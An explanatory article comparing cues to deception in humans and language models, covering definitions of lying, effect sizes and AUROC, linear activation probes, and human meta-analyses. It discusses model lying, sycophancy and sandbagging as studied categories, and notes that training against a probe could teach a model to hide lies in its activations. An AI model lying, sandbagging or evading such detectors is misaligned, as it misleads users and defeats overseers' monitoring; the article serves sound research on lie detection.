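# Universal and motive-specific cues to deception in humans and language models

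## Lies, motives, cues and how cues are scored

A cue to deception is anything measurable that differs, on average, between deceptive and honest communication. It can be a behaviour, such as a longer pause before an answer, or a feature of wording, such as the amount of detail in a story. Psychologists have spent decades looking for such cues in people, partly to help police and courts. In the 2020s computer scientists began looking for them in language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In a model, a cue can also be a pattern in the numbers it computes while it writes.

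Researchers studying deception in humans and in language models want to know whether a cue holds across motives. A cue may appear in every liar, whatever the motive, in which case finding it once would be enough. Or it may be specific to one kind of motive, and weaken, disappear or even reverse when the liar has a different one.

A job applicant says she ran a team of twelve when it was a team of four. A suspect tells a detective he was at home during a burglary he committed. A dinner guest tells the friend who cooked that a dreadful stew was delicious. All three say something they know is false and hope the listener will believe it, but they have little else in common.

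### Deception and lying

Bella DePaulo and colleagues' 2003 review, *Cues to Deception*, is still the usual starting point for the human evidence. It defines deception as a deliberate attempt to mislead. An applicant who misremembers her start date is therefore not deceiving anyone, because her mistake is honest. A true statement can be deceptive if it is meant to mislead. If a burglary happened at nine, a suspect who truthfully says "I was home by half past ten" can still be deceiving the detective.

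The definition also covers attempts that fail. Philosophers often require the attempt to succeed. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes the standard view that deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief, so a suspect whose lie the detective sees through has only tried to deceive. It would be odd to exclude failed attempts from the study of cues, since they include the lies whose signs somebody noticed.

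A lie is a narrower kind of deception, in which the speaker presents a statement as true while believing it to be false. The applicant, the suspect and the guest all tell lies, while the remark about half past ten is deception without a lie. False statements in jokes, fiction and role play are not lies, because the speaker does not mean anyone to take them as fact. A lie can also turn out to be true. An applicant who claims a qualification she thinks she failed to get has lied, even if she actually passed.

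It is hard to tell what a language model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models lie under pressure, infers belief from consistent answers. It gives the model a prompt that supplies a reason to say something false about a fact, then asks about the same fact three times in neutral terms, with two further indirect questions when the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, the benchmark counts the model as having no belief about the fact, and therefore as unable to lie about it. If they are consistent and the answer under pressure contradicts them, it counts that answer as a lie. A model that gives the same wrong figure for the 2020 US poverty rate with and without pressure is scored as inaccurate but honest.

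*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a quicker method. It counts a reply as a lie when the researchers have told the model to deceive and the model gets a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right.

Neither method checks that the model intends to mislead anyone. Ren and colleagues include that intention in their definition but rely on their scenarios to produce it. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, leave it out and note that this makes their definition broader than everyday usage. The *aletheia retrospective*, an account of a 2026 lie-detection contest by the research group EleutherAI, gives an example in which a model announces that it will give a deceptive answer and then says that Ankara is in Luxembourg. The contest's definition of a lie depends only on whether the model believes what it says, so this answer counts as a lie even though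 it would mislead nobody. A signal that marks "lies" in a model study may therefore mark something slightly different, such as saying the opposite of what the model would otherwise say.

Some AI researchers also leave belief out of their definition of deception. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, call outputs deceptive if they systematically induce false beliefs in the people who receive them, which includes a citation the model made up because it lacked a real one. This definition suits people concerned about harm to users, but it is poorly suited to a search for cues, because a model with no contrary belief has no such belief to conceal. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) draws the line by cause. It distinguishes a model that may repeat a popular misconception merely because its training made that continuation likely from one that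 favours a falsehood for its effect on the reader.

### Motive, incentive, form and setting

Motive is what the deceiver wants from the deception. Armas-Vargas, Marrero and Hernández-Cabrera (2023) point out in *Psychometric properties of the CEMA-A questionnaire* that lying is a means to some other goal. For example, someone who claims to be at home while visiting a lover mainly wants to seem faithful.

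One scheme they review sorts lies by whether they serve the liar or somebody else, and by whether they gain a benefit or prevent a harm. The applicant lies for her own benefit and the suspect for his own protection. The guest lies for the cook's sake, but it is hard to say whether he is giving pleasure or sparing pain, a difficulty that also arose in the interviews behind the scheme. The questionnaire that Armas-Vargas and colleagues gave to 1,722 adults in the Canary Islands yields a different set of motives: shame and insecurity, keeping social life smooth, personal advantage, and malice. There is no agreed list of motives, so whether a cue counts as specific to one depends partly on how one classifies them.

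Incentive is how much a liar stands to gain or lose depending on whether the lie succeeds. Two job applicants may tell the same lie for the same reason, to get hired, but one wants a summer job and the other needs the income to keep her house. In a laboratory, researchers can raise the incentive by paying people whose lies succeed, although the money arguably also adds a new motive.

Form is how someone deceives. Shi and colleagues distinguish fabrication, which produces false content, from omission, which holds back something relevant, and pragmatic distortion, which uses framing or emphasis to mislead with true statements. The suspect and the guest fabricate. The applicant exaggerates, which falls somewhere between fabrication and distortion because she did run a team. Keeping quiet about why she left would be omission.

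Research on models focuses mostly on fabrication. All 50 benchmarks in Shi and colleagues' survey test it, while nine test omission and only three touch on pragmatic distortion. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* that a lie detector scores only what a model asserts. It can therefore miss a model that conceals a great deal without asserting anything false.

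Setting means the circumstances of the deception, such as who is listening, whether the liar speaks or writes, and how long the liar had to prepare. For a language model, it also includes the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation.

In real life all of these vary together. The suspect wants something different from the guest, but he also has far more to lose and faces a trained questioner. If a study found that suspects pause before they lie and dinner guests do not, the cause could be the motive, the stakes or the interview room. To isolate motive, a researcher would need to keep the false sentence, the room and the stakes the same and change only the reason for the lie. The applicant might say "a team of twelve" once to get the job, and once to cover for a former boss who had put that number in a reference.

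Studies of language models also group lies by motive in some cases and by other features in others. Hopkins and colleagues use categories that include sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken view against the model's own earlier answer), sandbagging (denying or hiding an ability) and roleplay. Sycophancy describes something like a motive, sandbagging what the model hides, and roleplay a setting. If a detector works on sycophancy and fails on sandbagging, we can't tell from the category labels alone which difference between them caused the failure.

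It is also less clear what a motive is in a model. Shi and colleagues imagine a chatbot that falsely tells a user that strong clinical evidence supports a supplement for treating anxiety. The model may lack the facts. It may have them but agree with the user anyway because its training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief would serve. The chatbot's statement is the same in all three cases, so in experiments a model's "motive" usually means the reason to lie that the prompt or the training supplies.

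### Effect size and AUROC

Psychologists usually report the strength of a cue as an effect size, d. This is the average for lies minus the average for truths, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely cases vary around their average. Suppose honest applicants hesitate 5.0 times a minute on average and lying ones 5.6 times, with a standard deviation of 2 in both groups. Then d = (5.6 − 5.0)/2 = 0.30.

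A positive d means people show more of the behaviour when lying, and a negative d means they show less. A cue with d = −0.30 would be as useful as one with d = 0.30 to a detective who knew which direction to expect. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Because the standard deviation is in the denominator, d also depends on how much the people being compared vary. Among applicants who vary half as much, the same 0.6 extra hesitations would give d = 0.60 instead of 0.30.

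People who build lie detectors for language models tend to report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest statement. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, honest statements tend to score higher than lies.

It is possible to turn one measure into the other. Picture the scores of truths and of lies as two bell curves of equal width whose centres are d standard deviations apart. Take the score of a random lie and subtract the score of a random truth. The difference averages d, and since it inherits scatter from both statements, its own standard deviation is √2 instead of 1. The lie wins whenever the difference is above zero, so

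AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Salgado (2018), in *Transforming the area under the normal curve (AUC) into Cohen's d*, gives the relation from the other end, as d = √2 × z(AUROC), with z the inverse of Φ. A d of 0.10 comes to an AUROC of about 0.53, a d of 0.30 to about 0.58, and a d of 0.55 to about 0.65. Given one liar and one truth-teller, then, a detective who went by the hesitations in the example would pick the liar 58 times in 100, against 50 for a coin.

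The formula assumes normal distributions (bell curves) with equal spread. If lies vary more widely than truths, perhaps because some liars freeze and others babble, the result is only approximate. The measurements also differ even when they share a scale, because a human d usually describes a single behaviour, while a model's AUROC often describes a score that combines thousands of numbers and has been tuned by a researcher to separate lies from truths.

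### Lies caught and false alarms

AUROC measures how well a score ranks statements, but acting on the score also requires a threshold above which a statement is called a lie. The detection rate is the share of lies above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of honest statements above it. Lowering the threshold raises both. Since most statements are honest and false accusations are harmful, researchers often fix the false-alarm rate, commonly at 1%, and report the detection rate at that level.

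That figure can be far lower than the AUROC would lead one to expect. For bell curves of equal spread it works out as follows:

| d | AUROC | Lies caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.53 | 1.3% |
| 0.30 | 0.58 | 2.1% |
| 0.55 | 0.65 | 3.8% |
| 1.81 | 0.90 | 30% |
| 2.33 | 0.95 | 50% |
| 3.29 | 0.99 | 83% |

AUROC measures how often a detector scores a random lie above a random honest statement, but at a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector catches a lie only if it scores above about 99% of honest statements. Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 misses half of all lies at that rate. If 100 of 10,000 statements are lies, it flags 50 of them along with 99 honest statements, so about two-thirds of the statements it flags are honest.

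The threshold can also be wrong. It is usually set using a sample of honest statements. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that their detector caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false alarm rate. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found an error in the code that set the threshold, and after they corrected it the figure was 73.2%. EleutherAI's published tables include a detector with an AUROC of 0.950 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.635 on the same data. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements let through, so 0.5 is again guessing.) That detector ranked the statements well, but its threshold was badly set. Hopkins and colleagues report AUROC because it does not depend on the threshold. It is therefore the fairer measure of whether a cue carries over to a new kind of lie, but the detection rate is needed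 to judge whether anybody could use the cue.

### Activations, directions and probes

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, called activations, and computes new ones layer by layer before it produces the next word. Much of the search for a general mark of lying uses these activations, but not every model cue comes from them. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) describes a detector that instead scores the model's answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions asked after a suspected lie.

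If the list had only two numbers, each statement would be a point on a graph. Suppose a model plays the job applicant, and its honest statements average (1, 1) while its lies average (3, 2). The direction from the honest average to the lying average is (2, 1), or two steps across and one step up. A statement's score along this direction is twice its first number plus its second. Honest statements score 3 on average and lies score 8. The direction and a threshold halfway between those scores, at 5.5, make a complete linear probe. A statement at (2.5, 1) scores 6, so the probe flags it as a lie.

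Real probes do the same sum with thousands of numbers. The probe in EleutherAI's contest entry also used the difference between two averages as its direction. Other researchers set the weights with a fitting procedure.

Suppose the model now plays the dinner guest, whose honest statements still average (1, 1), and we keep the applicant's probe. If the guest's lies average (1, 3), they score 5. That is above the honest average of 3, so lies still tend to rank higher, but most fall below the threshold and the probe misses them. If they average (0, 3), they score 3, the same as honest statements, and the probe is no better than guessing. If they average (0, 2), they score 2, and statements with higher scores are more likely to be honest. In all three cases the guest's lies differ from his honest statements, so a probe built from his own lies could detect them even where the applicant's direction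 fails.

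## What "universal" can mean, and why a common cue might exist

Someone who says there is a universal cue to lying could mean any of four things. These claims require very different amounts of evidence, and a result that refutes one may not affect the others.

In the most demanding sense, a universal cue is a perfect sign, one that accompanies every lie and no honest statement, like Pinocchio's nose. The psychologist Paul Ekman writes in *Telling Lies* (1992) that people have "no sign of deceit itself", meaning that no gesture, expression or twitch shows on its own that someone is lying.

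A consistent cue only has to point the same way in every setting. Hesitation is a consistent cue if liars hesitate more than truth tellers on average in every group, from job applicants to suspects to dinner guests, even if many liars don't hesitate at all. A consistent cue can be very weak, since an effect size of d = 0.05 in every setting would qualify.

An average cue is universal in a still weaker sense. Its effect differs from zero when researchers pool all the settings they have studied, though it may be absent or reversed in any one of them.

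A common rule is a single way of scoring statements that tends to rank lies above truths in every setting. It may combine several measurements, none of which has to change in the same direction in every setting. For example, lies told out of fear might raise one measurement by 2 and lower another by 1, while lies told to please lower the first by 1 and raise the second by 2. Each measurement rises under one motive and falls under the other, but their sum rises by 1 under both.

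### Averages and single settings

Every consistent cue is also an average cue, but not every average cue is consistent. Suppose hesitation has a d of 0.4 among applicants, suspects and used-car dealers, and −0.4 among dinner guests. The average across the four settings is 0.2, so liars hesitate more overall, but a host who used this finding to judge her guests would do worse than chance.

More studies would not help the host. A confidence interval around an average shows how precisely researchers know that average, so it narrows as studies accumulate, however much the settings differ. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (2026) recommends also reporting a prediction interval, which should contain the true effect in a new, similar study 95% of the time.

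The confidence interval for a cue's average effect can be much narrower than the prediction interval for its effect in a new setting. For example, a hundred studies might test the same cue, each in a different setting, with an average d of 0.2 across studies. If the true effects vary between settings with a standard deviation of 0.2, and each study has sampling error of the same size, the confidence interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.26, well above zero, while the prediction interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.6. If the true effects also follow a bell curve, the cue's effect is reversed in about one setting in six.

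Reviews often report I², the share of the variation between results that comes from real differences between studies rather than sampling error. In this example it is 50%. It would still be 50% if the average d were 0.8, but then hardly any setting would show a reversal. *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis* (2026) similarly warns that a high I² for a medical treatment can occur whether its effects are all beneficial or range from beneficial to harmful.

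### A rule that fails in a new setting

A rule learned in one setting can fail badly in another even though a different rule would have worked in both. Suppose researchers take two measurements of every statement. In setting A, lies average 1 unit higher than truths on the first measurement and 2 units higher on the second, a shift of (1, 2). In setting B, the shift is (1, −2).

Someone who has seen only A might reasonably weight each measurement by how much it differs between lies and truths there, scoring each statement as the first measurement plus twice the second. Lies in A then score 5 points above truths (1 + 4), but lies in B score 3 points below them (1 − 4), so the rule gets the direction wrong in B. The weights (1, 0), which ignore the second measurement, put lies 1 point above truths in both settings.

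If the two measurements vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1 among lies and among truths, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | d in A | AUROC in A | d in B | AUROC in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First measurement plus twice the second | 2.24 | 0.94 | −1.34 | 0.17 |
| First measurement only | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.76 |

The common rule is much worse in A than the rule learned there, so nobody working only in A would choose it. Somebody learning from both settings at once would find it. If A and B contribute equally, and honest statements look the same in both, the average shift is (1, 0), which is the common rule.

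A failure to transfer therefore does not prove that no common rule exists. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about language models, and reports that a probe trained on many kinds of falsehood together worked where probes trained on one kind had failed. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) had already suggested that such failures may occur because a probe trained on one or a few datasets relies on quirks of those datasets. In the example, the second measurement could be statement length, if the lies happened to be longer than the truths in A and shorter than the truths in B.

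But a common rule can also be too easy to find. Any two settings have one unless their shifts point in exactly opposite directions, as (1, 2) and (−1, −2) do. With only two measurements, three settings can be enough to rule one out. For example, if the shifts are (1, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), no weights score lies higher than truths on average in all three settings. But a language model provides thousands of measurements. As long as no setting's shift is a weighted sum of the others, some set of weights will score lies higher on average in every setting, though the difference may be tiny compared with the ordinary variation between statements.

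If a researcher fits a rule to eight kinds of lie and it works on new examples of those eight, we still don't know whether it would work on a ninth. The researcher can find out by fitting the rule without one kind and then testing it on that kind.

### The argument for a common cue

The case for expecting a common cue has four premises:

1. Every liar asserts something they do not believe.
2. Doing so puts the liar in a distinctive internal state.
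3. That state affects something an observer can measure.
4. What the liar wants does not mask or reverse the effect.

If all four are true, a consistent cue exists, though it may be weak. If one is false in some setting, a consistent cue might still exist, but this argument would no longer be a reason to expect it.

The first premise is true of lies by definition. It need not hold for other kinds of deception, so the argument covers only lies.

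The definition of lying also determines which cases can count against a universal cue. Ekman excludes polite untruths because the person who hears them has in a sense consented to be misled. His example is a hostess who accepts a guest's excuse for leaving early and doesn't check whether it is true. By that definition, the dinner guest who praises the stew is not lying, so a cue can be absent in him and still be universal. The broader definition used here counts his praise as a lie, so a universal cue has to cover him too.

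### Whether lying has a state of its own

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, and psychologists have proposed several candidates for the distinctive state. In the four-factor theory of Miron Zuckerman and colleagues, deception involves general arousal, feelings such as anxiety and guilt, mental effort, and attempts to control one's behaviour so as to seem honest. *Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars* (Walczyk, Igou and colleagues, 2013) reviews this theory alongside its rivals.

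The polygraph measures arousal by recording pulse, blood pressure, breathing and the skin's electrical conductivity. In the most common procedure, the examiner compares a person's reactions to two kinds of question, one about the crime ("Did you kill...?") and one that most people lie about, such as whether they ever stole anything from work. Liars are supposed to react more strongly to the first and innocent people to the second. A panel of the US National Research Council criticised the procedure in 2003. According to Walczyk and colleagues, the assumption that lying causes more arousal than telling the truth is still unproven, and the test wrongly classes many honest people as liars.

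An innocent man has good reason to be frightened when a detective asks whether he killed his wife. A detective who takes that fear as a sign of guilt makes what Ekman, in *Articles About Lying*, calls Othello's error. Othello took Desdemona's fear as proof that she had betrayed him, but a person who fears being disbelieved looks the same as one who fears being caught.

A different polygraph procedure, the guilty knowledge test, has a better record. The examiner asks how the victim died, offers several possible answers, and watches for a stronger reaction to the correct one. An innocent person should not be able to tell which answer is correct. The person being tested doesn't have to reply, so the procedure detects recognition, whether or not the person lies.

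Feelings vary even more from one lie to another. *Telling Lies* describes three that can give a liar away: fear of being caught, guilt, and "duping delight", the pleasure of fooling someone. Ekman expects the most guilt when the lie is selfish, the victim is unwilling and the liar knows the victim personally. He expects the most delight when the victim is known to be hard to fool, or when others are watching and enjoying the performance. An embezzler might feel all three, while a poker player who bluffs may feel fear and delight but should feel no guilt, since the rules allow bluffing.

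Ekman's example of delight is a fellow student in Chicago in the early 1950s, when stealing from the university bookstore was fashionable. While the others took a few books each, this student moved on to large art books and lingered at the cash register with them under his arm, daring the clerks to ask. His visible enjoyment helped give him away, and almost five hundred stolen books turned up in his dormitory room. A student who stole and lied because he couldn't afford textbooks would presumably have looked quite different.

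On this account, the signs of lying are signs of fear, guilt or delight, so they should change with the liar's reasons for lying. But Burgoon (2018), in *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar*, notes that deception can bring negative feelings, positive ones, a mixture, or arousal without any particular feeling, and that liars with little at stake may feel nothing unusual.

### Mental effort and three hard cases

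Mental effort looks more promising, because it follows from the structure of a lie rather than from how the liar feels about it. In Walczyk and colleagues' model of deceptive answering, hearing a question usually brings the truth to mind automatically, and an honest speaker can stop there. A deceptive speaker then decides to lie, holds back the true answer, and constructs a false one that is plausible and fits what the listener knows.

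There is evidence that lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth, on average. Participants in *Good Liars Are Neither 'Dark' Nor Self-Deceptive* (2015) reported more mental load, guilt and anxiety when they lied. In *When is Deceptive Message Production More Effortful than Truth-Telling?*, Burgoon (2015) cites a pooled analysis of brain-imaging studies in which eight of 13 regions were consistently more active during deceptive answers than truthful ones. But she also lists 13 factors that can shrink or reverse the difference in effort.

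Rehearsal can make lying easier. Suppose a suspect has practised his alibi for a week. In the model of Walczyk and colleagues, when the detective asks where he was, he only has to remember that he plans to lie and recall the answer he prepared. This takes less effort than deciding to lie and inventing a story on the spot. An honest man asked about an ordinary evening three months ago may well have to think harder than the rehearsed liar.

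A polite lie told out of habit is a more extreme case. The guest has said "delicious" at so many dinners that the word is ready before he has thought about the stew. The cook wants to hear it, and the consequences will not be serious if she sees through him. It is hard to name one of Zuckerman's four factors that must be present. The first premise still holds, because he believes the stew is dreadful, but he may not be thinking about that belief when he speaks.

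Burgoon points out that telling a dying patient the truth can be harder than inventing a hopeful falsehood. A doctor who tells the truth may hesitate, choose her words carefully and feel wretched. Every cue is a difference between lies and truths, so it can reverse when honest speakers behave differently, even if liars behave as before.

Motive can directly affect how much effort a lie takes. Burgoon describes research in which people who stood to gain from cheating, and had little time to reflect, sometimes told a self-serving lie faster than the truth. Other experiments found that people who were thinking about their social bonds lied faster for their group's benefit than for their own. A long pause would be a poor cue to such lies.

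### Truth tellers make an effort to look honest too

Zuckerman's last factor is control. Liars watch their own behaviour because they want to seem honest, but so do most people telling the truth to someone who might not believe them.

Bella DePaulo describes lying as a form of self-presentation. People decide what impression they want to make, try to create it, and judge how well they did. Honest and dishonest job applicants both do this in an interview. In their 2003 review, DePaulo and colleagues suggest that liars may not embrace what they are saying as fully as honest people do, and may feel that they are performing more deliberately. Both are differences of degree, so the theory predicts mostly faint cues.

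*Intrinsic motivation in a virtual reality mock crime* (2024) gives some support to the idea that honest people also make an effort to be believed. The researchers expected participants who were about to lie in an interview to report intending more effort than those who were about to tell the truth, but found no significant difference. Nobody had offered the participants money to succeed, so they seem to have been motivated by their own wish to do well. However, the study measured intended effort, so it doesn't show that lying and telling the truth took equal work.

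The hard cases suggest that the best candidate for a state common to all lies is something close to the bare mismatch between what the speaker says and what they believe. Fear, guilt and strain don't qualify, because each is missing from some lies and present in some truths. The case of someone who says "delicious" out of habit makes it doubtful that even the mismatch is always active in the mind.

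### From the state to something measurable

The third premise is that the distinctive state, if lying produces one, affects something an observer can measure. *Nonverbal cues to deception* (2024) identifies this assumption as the basis of theories of cues in general, in which differences in emotion, mental load and attempted control are expected to show up in behaviour.

For emotion, at least, the link between what people feel and what their faces show is loose. Burgoon's article on microexpressions (very brief facial expressions) describes an experiment in which people watched the scene from *The Shining* where Jack Nicholson comes after his wife with an axe. Fourteen reported feeling only disgust, but just one of them showed the facial movements that researchers associate with disgust. Eleven reported surprise, and none showed the standard expression for it. The two who reported fear did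 look afraid. The sample is small, but it is enough to show that people can feel an emotion without making the matching face.

Whether a state is measurable also depends on who is measuring. In *Good Liars*, people took 5.5 seconds on average to begin a lie and 4.1 to begin a true statement, a difference easily measured with a stopwatch. The other participants, who judged which statements were true, did barely better than chance, averaging 0.08 on a scale where 0 means no ability to tell lies from truths. So poor human lie detection is not good evidence that there were no cues to detect.

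Burgoon adds that it is also unsafe to infer from behavior whether someone is lying. A pause may come from the effort of lying or of remembering, and a liar may work hard without showing it.

### What the liar is trying to do

The fourth premise bears most directly on motive. Liars try to produce a particular impression rather than simply leaking their inner state, and the impression they want depends on why they are lying.

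Suppose the suspect and the dinner guest are equally uncomfortable. The suspect wants to look calm, so he sits still. The guest wants to look delighted, so he smiles, leans forward and gestures. Compared with honest people in the same situations, the suspect may move less and the guest more, even though both feel the same discomfort.

The theories give some reason to expect this. Zuckerman and colleagues' review found that liars fidget and blink more, which fits with liars being nervous. Burgoon (2018) argues for a "rigidity effect", in which liars who have a lot at stake and no time to prepare move and blink less. Both processes could occur in the same person. If nerves add three fidgets a minute, a liar whose self-control removes two will fidget more than an honest person, while one whose self-control removes five will fidget less. Burgoon speculates that the rigidity increases with distress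 and higher stakes, and decreases when the liar has had a chance to plan.

In *Telling Lies*, Ekman argues that liars concentrate on controlling what they expect other people to watch, mostly their words and then their face, and neglect their body and voice. A cue might therefore survive in a channel that liars neglect, but only until they learn that somebody is watching it.

David Buller and Judee Burgoon went further in interpersonal deception theory, treating a lie as part of an exchange in which the liar watches the listener for signs of doubt and adjusts, while the listener reacts to the liar. On this view, a liar's behaviour depends on the relationship, the listener's suspicions and how long the two have been talking, so we should not expect a single profile of lying to fit every encounter.

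Buller, Burgoon and colleagues (1994), in *Interpersonal deception*, tested this with one group of novices and one of military intelligence instructors. The interviewees answered two questions truthfully and then either lied outright, concealed information or gave evasive answers. The researchers made half of the interviewers suspicious beforehand. They reported that "no clear behavioral profile emerged for deception in general." Behavior depended heavily on the type of deception, the interviewer's suspicion and how well the interviewer and interviewee knew each other. Participants rated the evasive answers as the briefest, vaguest and most hesitant of the three types, and the outright lies as the least so.

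That weakens the case for a consistent behavioural cue, but the experiment compared forms of deception and settings without varying the liars' motives. A common rule could also exist without a clear profile, since some weighted combination of several behaviours might stay constant while each of them changes.

### A model whose internal state can be read

The third premise changes most for a language model. Researchers with access to a model's activations can look for its internal state there, instead of relying on outward signs like a person's face or voice. They still have to know what to look for among thousands of numbers.

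The first premise is harder to apply to a language model because a researcher has to infer what the model believes. *How to Catch an AI Liar* counts a false statement as a lie only if the model demonstrably "knows" the truth.

Most of the human reasons don't carry over to the second premise. We need not assume that a model fears being caught or feels guilty. Effort doesn't carry over in any simple way either, because a standard language model passes each word through the same number of layers whether the word is true or false. It can use more computation on a lie only by writing more, for instance by reasoning before the answer. The mismatch between statement and belief is still a candidate. A model that gives a wrong answer on purpose may well have to represent the right one to avoid it, though a model that merely goes along with a user might not.

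The fourth premise applies differently to language models. A model has no facial expression to control, and in ordinary use nothing trains it to disguise its activations, although a developer who penalised a model whenever a probe detected a lie might end up training it to do so. But the reason for lying can still affect the measurement, because it usually comes from the prompt, which the model represents in the same activations that the probe reads. If every lie in the training data follows a threat, the probe may partly learn to recognise threats. Its score could then drop or even reverse on lies told to please a user, as the rule learned in setting A did in setting B.

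Researchers can isolate the motive for deception more cleanly in models than in people, because they can change only the reason given in the prompt and compare the resulting activations number by number.

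## Human cues averaged over all kinds of lie

*Cues to Deception* (DePaulo et al., 2003) combined 1,338 estimates of 158 cues from 120 samples of people, averaging each cue across every kind of lie that researchers had studied. Most of the lies came from laboratory experiments, where students typically misstated their opinions or misdescribed something they had seen. This kind of meta-analysis can show which cues distinguish lies from truths on average, but not whether they do so consistently across different kinds of lie.

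Most of the effects were small. Among the 88 cues with at least three estimates, the median effect size was 0.10, ignoring whether liars showed more or less of the behaviour. A detective who used a typical cue to judge which of two people was lying would be right about 53 times in 100.

Some cues were more strongly linked to lying. Liars gave fewer details, seemed more tense and spoke at a higher pitch. They also showed less "verbal and vocal immediacy", meaning they came across as less direct and more distant. Their stories contained fewer ordinary imperfections, such as admitting they had forgotten something. DePaulo and colleagues concluded that liars are less forthcoming than truth tellers, tell less compelling stories and make a worse impression.

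| Cue | d | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperativeness | −0.66 | 3 |
| Verbal and vocal immediacy | −0.55 | 7 |
| Admitting lack of memory | −0.42 | 5 |
| Amount of detail | −0.30 | 24 |
| Tension | 0.27 | 16 |
| Pitch of voice | 0.21 | 12 |
| Length of response | −0.03 | 49 |
| Time taken to respond | 0.02 | 32 |
| Eye contact | 0.01 | 32 |
| Smiling | 0.00 | 27 |

There is plenty of data on the cues at the bottom of the table. *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) reanalysed the same studies and counted 1,491 people in those on eye contact, compared with 373 in those on immediacy. We can therefore be fairly confident that the average difference in eye contact is close to zero, although opposite effects in different settings could be cancelling out.

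Raters judge a speaker's immediacy, tension and cooperativeness by impression, whereas they can count smiles. Tension is hard to trace to particular behaviours. Hartwig and Bond note that fidgeting, blushing and stumbling over words have no systematic link with lying, though liars do have wider pupils and higher voices. Raters may be responding to a combination of signs that are each too slight to detect alone.

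### Words counted by computer

A computer can count words without forming an impression of anybody. Hauch, Blandon-Gitlin and colleagues (2015), in *Are Computers Effective Lie Detectors?*, pooled 44 studies that used software in this way and calculated average effects for 79 cues. The detailed results appear in Hauch's dissertation, *Meta-analyses on the detection of deception* (2015), which includes the same analysis. The researchers grouped most of the cues by what theories of lying predict:

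| Prediction about liars | Measure | d (positive = more in lies) |
|---|---|---|
| More mental effort | Number of words | −0.24 |
| | Variety of content words | −0.48 |
| | Words such as "but" and "except" | −0.24 |
| Less certainty | Tentative words such as "perhaps" | −0.13 |
| More negative feeling | Negations such as "no" and "never" | 0.15 |
| | Anger words | 0.27 |
| More distance from events | First-person pronouns | −0.14 |
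| | Second- and third-person pronouns | 0.10 |
| Fewer sensory details | Sensory words in general | −0.06 |
| | Hearing words | −0.17 |

Several effects are in the predicted direction, but all are modest and some predictions failed. Liars used no more words for anxiety or sadness than truth tellers did. They also used slightly fewer tentative words, although the theory predicts more.

Liars' lower use of tentative words seems to conflict with DePaulo's review, in which raters found liars more uncertain (d = 0.30). Both findings could be right, because a listener can hear doubt in a speaker's voice that a count of words like "perhaps" would miss. Hauch suggests that liars may avoid such words for fear of seeming less credible, but knows of no direct evidence for this.

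The average effect for number of words hides large differences between studies. Across 42 studies, its confidence interval runs from −0.29 to −0.19, but individual studies range from −1.43, where liars said far less than truth tellers, to 1.25, where they said far more. The interval is narrow partly because the statistical model assumes that every study estimates the same true effect. Some of the other averages are sensitive to single studies. For example, liars use fewer first-person pronouns overall only if one leaves out a study in which they used many more (d = 1.63).

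### Amount of detail

Of these cues, amount of detail has the strongest evidence of being general. DePaulo's estimate of −0.30 draws on 24 samples, far more than the larger effects in the review. Hartwig and Bond obtained a correlation of −0.20 from the same data, equivalent to a d of about −0.4. *The Relationship between Complications, Common Knowledge Details and Self-handicapping Strategies and Veracity* (Vrij, Palena and colleagues, 2021) reports that Amado and colleagues found an effect of −0.55 in 2016. Vrij and colleagues' own meta-analysis gave values between −0.28 and −0.45, depending on which part of the interview they examined.

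Coders in this research count each new piece of information as a detail. A traveller who explains that she missed her friend at first because he was waiting at another entrance has given about seven details. An interviewer can't count details that quickly while also asking questions. A recording makes counting possible, but nobody knows how many details an honest person should give, because some people talk more than others and some events leave more to describe.

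Vrij and colleagues therefore tested three cues that are easier to notice. Truth tellers reported more complications, which make a story less simple, such as the mix-up over the entrances (d = −0.51 to −0.62). Liars gave more "common knowledge details", which anybody could supply without having been there, such as spending a couple of hours at a well-known museum (d = 0.40 to 0.46). They also gave more excuses for having little to say, such as saying that a bungee jump was over too quickly to describe (d = 0.37 to 0.50). An interviewer who hears many excuses and no complications has some evidence of a lie, not just a lack of evidence for the truth.

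But these results come from a narrow range of lies. The meta-analysis covers 14 studies from Vrij's own research programme, in which participants described a trip, a memorable event or a mock spy mission. All spoke to an interviewer and had some incentive to take part. We can't infer that detail would distinguish lies told to spare someone's feelings from truths.

The cue barely applies to some lies. A dinner guest who falsely calls the food "delicious" isn't telling a story, and an honest guest would probably use the same word. A suspect who needs an alibi for Tuesday can describe what he really did on Monday, with all the details of a genuine memory, and lie only about the day.

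The size of the cue also depends on whether people or software count the words. Using software, Hauch found no reliable difference between lies and truths in words for time or space, and hardly any in sensory words. Human coders find larger effects, which may be because they recognise relevant information that software misses, as Hauch believes, or because their results are partly inflated.

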